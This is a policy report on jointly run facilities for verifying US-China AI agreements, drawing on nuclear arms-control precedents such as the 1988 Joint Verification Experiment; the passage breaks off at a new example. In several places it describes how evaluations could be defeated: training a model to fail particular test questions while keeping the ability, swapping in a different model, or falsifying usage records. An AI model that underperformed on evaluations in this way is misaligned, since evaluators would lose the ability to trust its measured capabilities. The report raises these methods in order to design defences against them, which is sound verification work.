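# How rival states could jointly run technical facilities to check AI agreements

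## What a jointly run facility would check, and for whom

A joint evaluation centre is a facility that rival states control together, where they test AI models, or records of their use, against the terms of an agreement. No such centre is publicly known to exist. The idea comes from nuclear arms control, where adversaries have spent decades working out how to measure each other's secret objects without learning how to copy them.

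A state that holds back a dangerous model, or delays it until testing is over, loses ground if its rival only pretends to do the same. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that states may therefore refuse limits on their own AI unless they can check that others comply.

### Weights, evaluations, commitments

An AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights. Training a leading model means adjusting these weights on thousands of specialised chips over several months. After training, anyone who copies the file has the model. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

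An evaluation is a set of tests that measures what a model can do or tends to do. For example, testers might give a model several hundred problems that arise in growing a dangerous pathogen and count how many it solves. Determining a model's abilities directly from its weights would be better, but current methods for examining a model's inner workings are too weak to prove much to another party, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists.

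A cryptographic commitment is a short fingerprint of a file that fixes the file's content without revealing it. The owner combines the file *m* with a long random string *r* and puts both through a hash function *H*, a public formula that turns any input into a short string of fixed length. The owner publishes the result, *c* = *H*(*r*, *m*), and keeps *r* and *m* private. Nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with the same fingerprint, so the owner cannot swap files later without being detected. The random string stops a rival from identifying the file by hashing likely candidates and looking for a match. When the owner later loads *m* and *r* into a machine that both sides trust, the machine recomputes the hash and checks that it matches *c*. Both sides can use commitments, one for its model and the other for its tests, before either learns anything about the other's file.

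The inspected party is the state whose model, equipment or activity is examined, and the inspecting party is the state that wants proof of compliance. Baker and colleagues call them Prover and Verifier, terms from computer security. Two AI powers would each hold both roles in turn, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, when each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. Each state must therefore expect to grant any inspection rights it demands. The inspected party may also be a private company that owns the model, in which case its government has to bind it to the agreement. A third party may do the inspecting, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear non-proliferation.

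### Four claims, and how far a joint centre reaches

Suppose the agreement requires developers to test how much each new frontier model widens access to weapons of mass destruction, and to deal with any unmanageable risk before they deploy the model at scale. Baker and colleagues use this rule as an example. To be sure that a developer has complied, an inspecting party has to establish four things.

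1. The declarations are accurate. The inspected party really trained the model as it says it did, and that model really produced the outputs attributed to it.
2. The declared models have the required properties, such as an acceptable score on the weapons test. A state can be honest and still in breach. It might openly declare a deployment that lacked an approval, and hope that nobody notices.
3. The known data centres are fully accounted for, so that no declared cluster of chips spent part of the year on undeclared work.
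4. No hidden data centres exist, whether as an unlisted cluster inside a known site, a separate installation, or a large scattered collection of chips under one controller.

If all four hold, every large-scale use of AI chips complies. "Large-scale" means thousands of high-end chips running for several months. Baker and colleagues chose that threshold partly to keep inspectors away from small users, and they concede that a frontier model could be dangerous without being deployed at scale.

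A joint evaluation centre is best suited to checking whether a model has the properties an agreement requires. It would test the model and produce a result that both governments have reason to believe. But a good score means little if the model tested differs from the one in service, so the centre also has to help check that declarations are accurate. It can compare the models' fingerprints, and it can rerun recorded work on its own chips to see whether the declared model gives the recorded answer. Inspectors would need to control for the slight differences in output that identical models can produce between runs.

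Inspectors can check a data centre's work without repeating all of it. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a design in which devices at the data centre capture network traffic, the operator commits to the records, and inspectors later check a random sample in a room with no outside connection. The operator has to commit before the sample is drawn, because an operator who knew the sample in advance could fix just those records. If a fraction *f* of the records is false, a random sample of *n* catches at least one false record with probability of about 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. If one record in a hundred is false, a sample of 300 catches at least one about 95 per cent of the time.

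Sampling finds false records but not missing ones, so the known data centres need to account for all their computing time. Most of the equipment for this, such as network taps and power meters, goes into the data centres themselves. A joint centre can only analyse the data this equipment collects, for instance by checking whether the declared jobs explain a month of electricity use. That check requires estimating how much power a given job should draw on a given cluster, and Baker and colleagues list this estimate among the unsolved research problems.

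A joint centre can establish almost nothing about hidden data centres, because trusted chips in one building hold no information about an undeclared one. To find them, states would have to rely on intelligence agencies, satellite images, whistleblowers, interviews with staff and inspections that trace where chips went.

This limit matters more than it may seem. A state that means to cheat will choose the route with the lowest risk of discovery, so the whole regime detects cheating about as well as its weakest part does. Say inspectors would catch a false declaration nine times in ten and a hidden data centre two times in ten. The number that counts is then two in ten, and no improvement to the evaluation centre will raise it. (Baker and colleagues add that a cheat could also spread small violations across several routes, which makes the sum less tidy.)

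A joint centre therefore suits some agreements much better than others. Accurate declarations and a test result are enough to verify a positive claim about one known model, such as "The model that our companies sell abroad passed this test." A claim about everything a state might own, such as "We have no model more capable than this", needs all four checks. If negotiators start with the first kind of promise, a joint centre could be useful years before anyone solves the problem of hidden sites.

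A centre also cannot make up for a badly chosen rule. Even if inspectors prove that a model scored below the agreed threshold, the model may still be dangerous because the test measured the wrong thing. Baker and colleagues do not address this problem, which they consider separate and unsolved.

### What each side is afraid of losing

The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a "transparency-security tradeoff," in which information that would reassure a rival can also help it. This complicates even a single test, such as one that uses State B's secret set of questions to check whether State A's model can help someone build a biological weapon.

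If A sends its weights to B, B has a full copy of the model. If B sends its questions to A, A's developers can train the model to fail just those questions while keeping the underlying ability, and A may also learn how much B knows about such weapons. Letting B question the model over a network keeps the weights with A, but A still sees every question and could have connected a less dangerous model instead.

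Cryptography offers a partial solution. An article in Lawfare describes techniques that let one party run agreed code on its private data and convince another party that the result is right, while revealing only the result. Confidential computing, a set of security features in recent chips, aims to do something similar through hardware. Both sides read the test program in advance. A then supplies the weights and B the questions, both encrypted, and the chip lets only that program access them. The chip runs the program, keeps the inputs hidden, and signs the result so that both sides can confirm where it came from.

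A's remaining worry is that B has written questions that reveal more than they should. Baker and colleagues answer that the program can restrict its output to a pass or a fail. A thousand such results contain only a thousand bits, while a two-terabyte file of weights contains sixteen trillion, so B could not extract a model this way. But a pass or a fail on a hard test still reveals something about A's abilities that A may want to keep secret. Encryption can't prevent this, because the test is meant to give B the result.

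The UK AI Security Institute has piloted confidential safety evaluations with the AI developer Anthropic and OpenMined, an organisation that builds privacy software. Rival states would have a reason to attack one another's chips, which those partners did not. Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break current versions of confidential computing, and the UN board doubts that it would hold against every state. This is the best argument for a physical facility, because if neither side can trust the chip alone, both can guard the room it stands in. Proposals for a neutral data centre are based on this idea. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin School, likewise pairs special-purpose monitoring hardware in ordinary data centres with one data centre that all parties have verified.

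### Three approaches to verification

In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) divide the available methods into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, three approaches they regard as complementary. The paper has Chinese and Western authors and was published on 24 November 2026 by the Safe AI Forum, which brings scientists from both sides together on AI risks.

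Judging by their names, the three categories are similar to those in the UN board's brief. Oversight would cover people who check other people, such as auditors, inspectors and staff who report violations. Proof would cover evidence that can be verified without trusting whoever supplies it, such as commitments and cryptographic records. Infrastructure would cover the chips, sensors and buildings that the computation has to pass through.

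Nobody proposes relying on oversight, proofs or hardware alone, because each has limits. Oversight needs little new technology, and Baker and colleagues think that whistleblower schemes and interviews could give some assurance with little preparation. Its strength depends on how many people know of a violation and how loyal they are. Proofs depend less on human honesty, but they cover only what someone can state precisely enough to compute. Hardware checks could in principle detect the most, but experts disagree widely about their feasibility. The UN board found estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible. A joint evaluation centre would combine all three methods, with staff from both sides, commitments to models and tests, and machines that both sides have examined. Shih and colleagues write that the mechanisms differ in maturity and that finding arrangements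 acceptable to both countries will take more research and testing.

### Where the diplomacy stands

Washington and Beijing have so far agreed to talk and to warn each other. The government talks began in Geneva in May 2024, according to CCTV News' *中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), and resumed after Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington that September, the two governments established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, set its next session for November, and agreed on a channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) confirmed this from the Chinese side. The United States calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, after the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.

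Neither the US nor China has promised to let the other inspect anything. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, noted that the White House did not define "incident". Stan also quoted the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, who warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". A jointly run inspection centre would probably face the same objection.

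The public plans for November also left out verification. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, predicted talks on how to grade AI risks, which incidents to report and how fast, and how to bring in other countries. The American plans came a little closer to verification, as US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Comparing test methods is a plausible first step towards joint testing, but it doesn't require either side to give the other access to its models.

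It is unclear whether the dialogue session took place in November. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that Trump said afterwards they favoured "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what that meant. Five days after the meeting, a caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the session as due that month.

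The most definite outcome of Shenzhen was an understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Bessent described it in a Reuters report that does not mention verification (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A joint evaluation centre could do little to check such a promise, because testing a model cannot measure how commanders behave. *Verification for International AI Governance* says that detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons face severe political obstacles.

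## Testing the methods together before relying on them

Before the United States and the Soviet Union ratified their limit on nuclear test explosions, they tested methods for checking compliance together. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each country set off a nuclear device at its own test site while scientists from the other measured the yield, the energy the explosion released. The experiment is the closest precedent for any joint tests that might come out of the American and Chinese talks on evaluating AI.

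### A quarrel about 150 kilotons

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of July 1974 banned underground nuclear weapon tests above 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), the US arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons and Richard Nixon offered 100 in Moscow, but his defence secretary insisted on at least 150. Distant seismic stations could have monitored any of these limits, so ease of measurement had little to do with the choice. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union ratified the treaty for many years, though both said they were complying.

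Analysts estimate the yield of a distant nuclear test by averaging the size of the seismic waves that reach stations around the world. This gives a magnitude *M*, which they convert to a yield using a formula like *M* = *A* + *B* log *q* + correction, where *q* is the yield in kilotons. They get *A* and *B* from past explosions of known yield. The American formula rested on tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara, where hot rock deep under the sites absorbs much of the signal. The rock under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan absorbs less, so the same bomb produces a bigger signal there, and the correction has to account for this. When analysts applied the Nevada formula to an 80-kiloton American test in Alaska, they got an estimate of 300 kilotons.

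The US Air Force ran the monitoring network. Its scientific panel accepted in 1977 that Soviet readings needed correcting, but recommended only about half the correction that the data supported, to avoid underestimating a Soviet test. As a result, lawful tests near the limit could look like violations. According to Van der Vink and Paine, that choice led Washington, between 1981 and 1990, to accuse the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

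Officials also misread the method's random error. They rated seismic estimates as good to a factor of two, meaning 95 out of 100 readings of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300. Pentagon witnesses told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 might therefore have been 300 kilotons. But a state that plans to cheat can't control which way the error falls. A 300-kiloton test would read as 150 or less only about one time in 40, and it would be just as likely to read as 600 or more. Lamb (1988) pointed out in *Monitoring Yields of Underground Nuclear Tests Using Hydrodynamic Methods* that two such tests would both read as 150 or less only once in 1,600 tries.

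Moscow could easily have removed much of the uncertainty by disclosing the true yields of a few past tests, which would have let analysts calibrate the formula for Soviet rock. The treaty's original protocol provided for an exchange of yield data, but only once the treaty was ratified, and the Reagan administration wanted better measurement before ratifying. The exchange did not happen until June 1988.

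### The cable and the seismometer

The administration responded with a method called CORRTEX (Continuous Reflectometry for Radius versus Time Experiments), which measures the explosion at close range. Engineers drill a "satellite hole" about ten metres from the hole that holds the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. As the shock wave spreads, it crushes the cable. A recorder at the surface tracks the cable's shrinking length, which gives the radius of the shock wave from one millisecond to the next.

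At a given distance, a bigger bomb produces a faster shock wave. In Lamb's simplified model, the rock just behind the shock front moves at a speed *u*, where *u*² = 3*fW*/(4πρ*R*³). Here *W* is the yield, *R* the radius of the shock wave, ρ the density of the rock and *f* a number close to 0.5 that describes how the energy divides between motion and heat. The front travels at *D* = *A* + *Bu*, where *A* and *B* depend on the rock and differ from the *A* and *B* in the seismic formula. In granite, *A* is 2.8 kilometres per second and *B* is 1.45. The yield can be calculated from *R* and *D*, which the cable provides, and the remaining values, which come from rock samples.

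The equation also makes the method sensitive to errors in distance. For a given shock speed, the yield rises with the cube of the radius, so a ten per cent error in distance, or one metre in ten, becomes an error of about a third in yield. Van der Vink and Paine put the resulting error at about 50 kilotons for a test near the limit, in holes some 700 metres deep. The estimate also depends on which data the analyst uses. For a 62-kiloton American test in granite, data from one 4.5-millisecond window gave an average estimate of 110 kilotons, and a narrower window gave 60. Analysts needed experience with that kind of rock to know which window to use. Based on four trials in Nevada, the administration claimed that CORRTEX would be accurate to a factor of 1.3 at Soviet sites if the rock was of a familiar type, though officials often left out that condition in public.

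Moscow preferred seismology, partly because seismometers can stay a long way from the bomb, while CORRTEX brings foreign technicians within metres of a secret device. Soviet officials would reconsider their opposition to CORRTEX only if it proved to reveal nothing about the bomb's construction, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat*. CORRTEX also can't detect a secret test, because it needs a hole beside a bomb whose place and date the other side has announced. Seismology can detect secret tests, so it could help to police the complete ban on testing that the Soviet Union wanted. The Soviet Union had stopped its own tests from August 1985 to February 1987 in the hope that the United States would join in.

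### Two explosions

In December 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to measure explosions of 100 to 150 kilotons at each other's test sites (Los Angeles Times, *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests*). Each side visited the other's site first. Twenty Americans spent five days at the Semipalatinsk test site in Kazakhstan in January 1988, and their leader, Robert Barker, said they wanted to show that CORRTEX "does everything we say it does" (Los Angeles Times, *Soviets Open Nuclear Test Facility to U.S. Scientists*). A Soviet group toured the Nevada Test Site later that month. Photographs in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *JVE at Nevada Test Site* show the group visiting a trailer of CORRTEX instruments and watching workers bundle cable, a demonstration the Americans staged only for the visitors.

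The Soviet side let the Americans drill the satellite hole at Semipalatinsk with their own rig. The proposed rig weighed 50 tonnes, and an Air Force transport plane took on its first loads in Nevada in April. Another 59 tonnes of CORRTEX equipment followed in July. Soviet scientists brought their own seismic recorders to Nevada (Los Angeles Times, *Air Force Jet Delivers Monitors to Soviet Site*). The technicians had already been at work for weeks when the foreign ministers signed the 105-page agreement on the experiment at the end of May. The United States had 34 people at Semipalatinsk in June (Los Angeles Times, *Two Nuclear Devices Exploded at Once*), and 45 Soviet personnel were working in Nevada shortly before the test there.

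The two sides wrote the agreement expecting to distrust each other. In Nevada, Americans needed an invitation to enter the orange plastic fence around the Soviet trailers. Another fence enclosed the cables between the Soviet instruments and the bomb, with signs warning that guards could use deadly force. The Soviet visitors had to stay in the base town during the six tests that the United States ran on its own while they were there. Each side could search the other's personal belongings without restriction. On 17 July Soviet inspectors found tools, wire, and samples of soil and rock in crates that three Americans had packed. The State Department said the three would not return, and US officials called the incident a misunderstanding. Troy Wade, then the acting head of US nuclear weapons programmes, recalled in the UNLV Nevada Test Site Oral History Project's *Interview with Troy Wade* (2004)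 that both delegations included intelligence agents.

On 28 June the two sides finally exchanged the calibration data. Each side handed over the yields of five past tests, along with seismic and geological records and rock cores from its site. Wade said the Americans had never seen Soviet yields before.

The Nevada explosion, named Kearsarge, took place on 17 August, 616 metres underground, with seven senior Soviet scientists in the control room (Discover, *Testing Nuclear Weapons is More Important Than Ever*). It cost $25 million and was set off only so that it could be measured. The Soviet explosion followed at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. Each side was to try both methods at both sites.

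CORRTEX, the method the United States preferred, measured the Nevada explosion at about 155 to 163 kilotons, which was over the treaty limit. Soviet seismologists measured 140, which the Soviet news agency Tass said was the planned yield, under the headline "American CORRTEX Registers American 'Violation'". US officials insisted that the test was below the limit, and they may well have been right. An instrument accurate to within a factor of 1.3 can measure a 140-kiloton explosion as anything from about 108 to 182 kilotons. Van der Vink and Paine, who criticize CORRTEX, agree that it performed as promised.

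The Soviet explosion gave a cleaner comparison. In *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, Sykes and Ekstrom (1989) calculated a yield of 113 kilotons from seismic waves alone, using calibration curves that seismologists had derived beforehand. They report that this was very close to the on-site measurements.

Neither result could show which method was better, because two explosions are too few. An instrument that stays within its claimed error both times could still have a failure rate above 75 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Ruling out a failure rate above 5 per cent at that level takes 59 successes in a row. Outsiders could not add much either, because the US government refused to release the official yields of the Soviet explosion or the five earlier Soviet tests, even though Moscow had agreed to their release.

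### What the 1990 protocol adopted

The negotiators adopted both methods in a new verification protocol, which the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1974) reproduces. If a test had a planned yield above 50 kilotons, the inspecting party could measure it with cables in a satellite hole, take seismic readings at three named stations inside the other country, or do both. For tests above 35 kilotons, it could also check the hole and take rock samples, but above 50 it had to choose between this inspection and the cables. Up to 35 people could work on a normal cable measurement and up to five at each seismic station, and some of them had to speak the host's language fluently.

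Combining methods can reduce error. If *Z* methods are each accurate to within a factor of *K* and their errors are independent, their average is accurate to within a factor of *K* raised to the power 1/√*Z*. Two methods that are each accurate to within a factor of 1.3 would together be accurate to within a factor of about 1.2. The protocol also let both sides keep practicing their measurements. If a country ran fewer than two tests above 50 kilotons in any of the first five years, the other could still measure two of its largest tests.

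The equipment rules are probably the protocol's most reusable part. Well before any test, the inspecting party sends the inspected party a set of its equipment with circuit diagrams and instructions. The inspected party has 45 days to approve the equipment or explain in writing what is unacceptable. It may object only on grounds of safety, security, intrusiveness or the risk that the equipment would let radioactive gas escape.

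For each test, the inspecting party can deliver two identical sets of equipment in sealed containers. The inspected party picks one for use and adds its own seals. It may examine the other for up to 30 days without the inspecting party present. It first mixes the cables and sensors that go down the hole and randomly divides them into two new sets. An inspecting party that hid a listening device in one set would have an even chance of handing it to the examiners, and hiding one in both sets would make that certain. The inspected party can examine the equipment thoroughly without ever being alone with the set used for measurement.

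Joint control continued through the test itself:

- Both sides sealed the recording cabins whenever the inspecting team was away.
- The inspected party supplied a device for each cable, of a type that both sides had approved, to cut off any signal unrelated to the shock wave. It took sole control of the device before everyone withdrew.
- The inspecting team made two identical copies of the recordings. The inspected party chose one, and the team kept the other and no further data.
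- Afterwards the inspected party could examine the used equipment for another 30 days. If it wiped the memory, that did not count as damage.

The inspected party kept full control of the explosion and did not have to delay it if the visitors' instruments broke down through no fault of its own. A joint commission handled disputes.

The United States never used any of this on a Soviet test. The last Soviet test took place on 24 October 1990, before the treaty entered into force on 11 December.

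### Did the experiment make ratification possible?

In the usual account, given in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*, scientists at the two sites developed the confidence-building steps that made ratification possible in 1990. The order of events fits this account, and so does the protocol, which regulates the shipping, seals, fences and copies of data that the teams had just dealt with. Negotiators working from paper alone might have got these details wrong. Nick Aquilina, who ran the US Energy Department's Nevada office, told an interviewer from the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, that diplomats often insisted on measures that were not feasible.

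But the experiment did not resolve the technical argument, which critics thought was already settled. In May 1988, before either explosion, the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment had concluded that CORRTEX would not be significantly more accurate than well-calibrated seismology. The White House did not treat accuracy as an open question either, and the experiment was closer to a sales demonstration than to a test that CORRTEX could fail. A White House statement on the morning of the Nevada test, in the Reagan Library (1988), said that the United States hoped to give the Soviet Union what it needed to accept CORRTEX. A second statement, also in the Reagan Library (1988), announced on the day of the Semipalatinsk test that the experiments had demonstrated the method's effectiveness.

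Van der Vink and Paine go further, calling the threshold debate largely spurious and saying it delayed a complete test ban. They quote Frank Gaffney, who had just left the Pentagon, as saying that officials who opposed a ban regarded CORRTEX's limitations "as virtues", since working on it took time away from the ban. A Soviet foreign ministry official told Paine that Moscow had gone along to avoid offending Washington while the two negotiated bigger arms cuts. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that had its own seismic stations around Semipalatinsk. *The US National Resources Defense Council/Soviet Academy of Sciences Nuclear Test Ban* (Cochran, 1989) describes how 14 American scientists joined Soviet colleagues there in September 1987 to set off three large chemical explosions and test the stations. Paine therefore had a stake in seismology, but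 the Office of Technology Assessment, which had none, agreed with him on the accuracy.

Most likely, both governments already wanted a deal, and the experiment let them reach one without either conceding that its method was worse. Even so, they negotiated for almost two more years. Two good measurements would probably not have led to a deal if either side had not wanted one.

Participants tended to value the personal contact. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, thought the main result was the chance to talk to American nuclear physicists in person. The weapons laboratories went on to work together for more than 20 years. But these relationships had little influence on the governments. The two nuclear agencies celebrated the 25th anniversary together in 2013, but neither said anything about the 30th in 2018, when only the veterans exchanged letters, according to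 the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *30 Years Since a Historic Breakthrough*.

### Designing a trial for AI

The experiment had most of what a good trial needs. The test objects existed only to be measured, the two sides had exchanged calibration data beforehand, and their instruments worked side by side. But the two sides had not agreed on a measure of success. The Nevada test gave a reading of 163 against a limit of 150, and nobody had settled in advance whether such a result would count as a failure of the treaty, of the instrument or of neither.

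Suitable test objects are easy to find for AI, because anyone can download an open-weight model and neither side would reveal a secret by testing one. Suppose a test uses 200 cases built from such models, half of them honest. In the other half, one team has swapped in a smaller model, falsified one record in a hundred, or trained the model to fail particular questions. The other team, working blind, has to identify the dishonest cases. Before starting, both governments would agree on the share of cheats the method must catch, the share of honest cases it may wrongly flag, and how much it may reveal about a planted secret. After the test, the teams would swap roles. Unlike a nuclear explosion, an AI test can be repeated at little cost, so the governments could realistically require 59 successes in a row.

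Checking AI is harder than seismic monitoring in one respect, because a developer who knows the test can train a model to beat it, whereas rock doesn't change in response to a seismometer. This also weakens the case for averaging several methods, since a developer who has prepared for all of them can make them err in the same direction. A trial therefore needs people whose job is to defeat the methods.

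Two current pilots cover parts of this testing. Amodo, a hardware design company, has a rack for recomputation, which means rerunning recorded AI work. Lucid, a company that develops ways to verify AI chips, has an adversarial testbed for attacking the verification equipment. A company can't by itself provide a team from a rival state that has its own instruments and a real motive to break in.

National AI safety institutes have more experience of working across borders, though with friendly countries. In the first joint exercise of their international network, in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B. They found that small differences in method could change the results. Two governments arguing over a pass mark would need to know this early, and they could find out without revealing secrets. But no participant in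 the exercise was cheating or had anything to hide, and China does not belong to the network.

States can also rehearse inspections on paper. In October 1998, American and Russian specialists met in the Russian weapons town of Snezhinsk to play out two inspections under the treaty banning all nuclear tests. Each side wrote one scenario and played the inspected state in it, while the other played the inspectors. A joint panel of two members from each country judged both games. Both teams found the simulated explosion. The Russian inspectors flew over the whole area in a grid and laid out 30 seismic stations at fixed spacing, while the Americans went straight to suspicious features on the map.

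The game also revealed a disagreement that was not obvious from the treaty text. The American team wanted to spread its 12 hours of permitted flying over many short trips. A Russian evaluator replied that no country would accept this, and that the treaty's drafters had meant the flights to take place early in the inspection. It is much better to learn this in a game than during a real accusation. A paper exercise on AI could reveal similar disagreements over a phrase such as "access to the model", long before anyone builds a facility.

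### The risk of teaching a rival

Joint research can also make a rival better at building the technology both sides want to limit. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines how far cooperation in a given area would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner openings to do harm. It concludes that verification mechanisms and shared protocols may be suitable areas for cooperation.

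Most of what states would learn from a joint trial, such as how to seal a server, commit to a file or sample records, seems to do little to help anyone train a stronger model. Testing for dangerous abilities is more delicate. Testers have to draw out a model's best performance, and the techniques for this can be useful to a developer. A good set of questions about biological weapons is also sensitive. The first joint trials could avoid both problems by using harmless stand-in tasks, such as ordinary chemistry problems, since the aim is to test the procedure.

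Leaks of security flaws are harder to avoid, because a team that spends months attacking confidential computing may discover weaknesses that also affect commercial data centres. The two sides would need to agree beforehand on who is told about such a flaw and how soon the manufacturer can fix it.

Fear of passing on technology can also stop a trial that carries little risk. In 1979 the United States proposed setting up an American seismic station in the Soviet city of Obninsk, and the Soviets accepted a few months later. By then the Soviet Union had intervened in Afghanistan, and the United States withdrew its offer because new controls on technology exports covered the seismographic equipment. Export controls could also stop an AI trial that required sending advanced chips to China. That is a good reason to design the first trials around older hardware that both countries already have.

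## Choosing the site and deciding who controls it

A permanent centre needs a fixed site, whereas two teams can hold a trial in borrowed rooms. The host government can refuse visas, cut the power or send in soldiers. A state may guard a building abroad as it guards an embassy, but the host can still take it by force. *Verification for International AI Governance* treats such a seizure as a risk that every scheme has to plan for.

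Rival states have four broad options, which differ in who could enter the site, seize it, switch it off or spy on it.

| Arrangement | Who can enter | Who can seize it | Who can switch it off | Who can spy on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each side tests at home and reports | The state that owns the model | Nobody else, short of war | The owner | The rival, from outside only |
| Inspectors work inside the other side's facility | The host and the visitors it admits | The host | The host | The host, on the inspectors; the inspectors, on whatever they see |
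| An international body runs the site | The body's staff, if the host admits them | The host | The body, or the host by cutting the power | The host, and any state with a recruit on the staff |
| Both sides control a site in a third state | People whom both sides approve and the host admits | The host | Either side alone, or the host by cutting the power | The host from outside, each side's staff from inside |

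If the centre is in the inspected party's country, that state can monitor every signal leaving the building and be fairly sure that nobody is copying its model. But the inspecting party's secret tests are then on its rival's soil, and the host might tamper with the results. This site may still suit both sides when a state tests a military model against a generic, published rule, because only the model is secret, provided the inspectors can trust the machines. When the tests are secret too, each side has a good reason to refuse the other's territory.

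American inspectors worked for years at the gates of the Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk, so rivals can accept inspectors inside their borders. Those inspectors were looking for missiles, which are hard to hide at a gate. An AI test is harder to trust because it runs on machines that the host state may have altered before the inspectors arrived.

An international body could act as a neutral party between the states, though it would still need a host. *Verification for International AI Governance* takes no position on whether states should create one, but suggests that institutions help most when three or more states have to follow a complicated procedure together. The body could inspect AI systems directly, or check only that each country's own regulator enforces the agreed rules, as happens in civil aviation. Inspecting parties would probably prefer direct inspection because it gives them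 better information, while inspected parties would prefer the indirect kind because it protects their secrets. Members would also have to see enough of the body's work to trust it without learning each other's secrets. This is easier for the test-ban organisation's data centre in Vienna, because all member states may see its data.

### The case for testing at home

Sheehan (2026), who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues for "AI safety in parallel" in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*. He thinks binding, enforceable agreements are probably out of reach for now. Instead, each country would make its own AI safer because its own security requires it, whatever the other does. Officials would meet to compare ways of testing for dangerous abilities, such as discovering new pathogens or evading human control.

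The plan doesn't depend on trust: Americans need not believe Chinese officials who say they take a risk seriously, but technical talks often reveal whether the other side has thought hard about the problem. Sheehan thinks this is worth knowing because leaders who know nothing about a rival's safety work will assume there is none. He also wants to keep safety out of any bargain over American chip exports, since he expects half-hearted concessions to achieve little. He concedes that serious talk doesn't guarantee action and that the whole approach may not be enough.

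Sheehan does not propose formal reports, but governments could easily add them. Each would test its own models and send the other the scores. But a state could run a test ten times and report only the best result, or test a different model from the one it uses. A government that mainly fears an accident in a rival's laboratory can still gain a lot from parallel testing, because the rival also wants to prevent one. But the reports are of very little use if the government fears that the rival will secretly keep a model it promised to give up.

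### The neutral data centre

*Verification for International AI Governance* favours a "neutral mutually verified data center" for the most sensitive checks. A third state or an international institution would run it, and both rivals would inspect and monitor it. In normal operation, nothing would enter or leave without both rivals' consent. The host state should not be strongly aligned with either rival.

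The inspected state runs its AI in a data centre in its own country, on hardware that both sides have checked, and its machines produce cryptographic commitments to the work. It later loads the underlying records into the neutral site, where a confidential computation applies the inspecting state's secret tests to them. Both states learn the result, and the neutral site deletes the records. The inspected state keeps its own chips and data throughout, so anyone who stormed the neutral site would get at most what was held there at the time.

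To guard against even that, each side might reserve the right to wipe or destroy every device in the building that can store data, without asking the other. A state could use this right to escape a test it expected to fail, so the agreement would have to count a wiped test as not passed and require a repeat within days. Both sides would still hold the commitments, so neither could swap its files before the repeat.

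The Oxford report argues that the host would gain little diplomatic or military power from the site, apart from anything it stole. The host could still threaten to close the site at an awkward moment. Having sites in several countries would weaken that threat, but each site would need its own guards, inspections and treaty with its host.

States could also put far more computing power into neutral sites than the checks require, and train or run their AI there. Inspectors could then check the work on neighbouring machines, and no records would have to leave the building. Pooling chips would also discourage states from leaving the agreement, since a state that left could not expect to take its chips back. The report suggests that rivals might raise their shares gradually and in step. If each kept a tenth of its chips abroad, the loss would deter a state from leaving only if it expected to gain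 less than those chips were worth, and the deterrent would weaken as the chips aged. If the right to destroy everything also applied to a pooled site, each side could destroy the other's chips as well as its own.

The report leaves some of the hardest problems open. Construction could plausibly start at once, but no publicly known method reliably secures such a facility, and letting two rivals inspect it makes securing it harder. Cutting the site off from outside networks would block most remote theft, but it would also make the site difficult to monitor, because monitoring requires sending information out. If the monitors are cut off too, it is unclear how anyone would know that they still work honestly. Even a yes-or-no verdict from a human assessor needs some agreed way out of the building, and one suggestion is a flag that observers can see from far away. The report leaves the politics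 of choosing a host to others. It calls the development of neutral data centres, or the discovery that they are infeasible, "a major crux for the future of AI verification".

### A joint centre that opened

Two attempts by the United States and Russia to run a joint centre show how much such projects depend on legal and political details. In January 1995 a research rocket launched from Norway looked like an American nuclear missile on Russian radar. In September 1998 Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed to share data from their early-warning systems, so that neither country would start a war over a false alarm.

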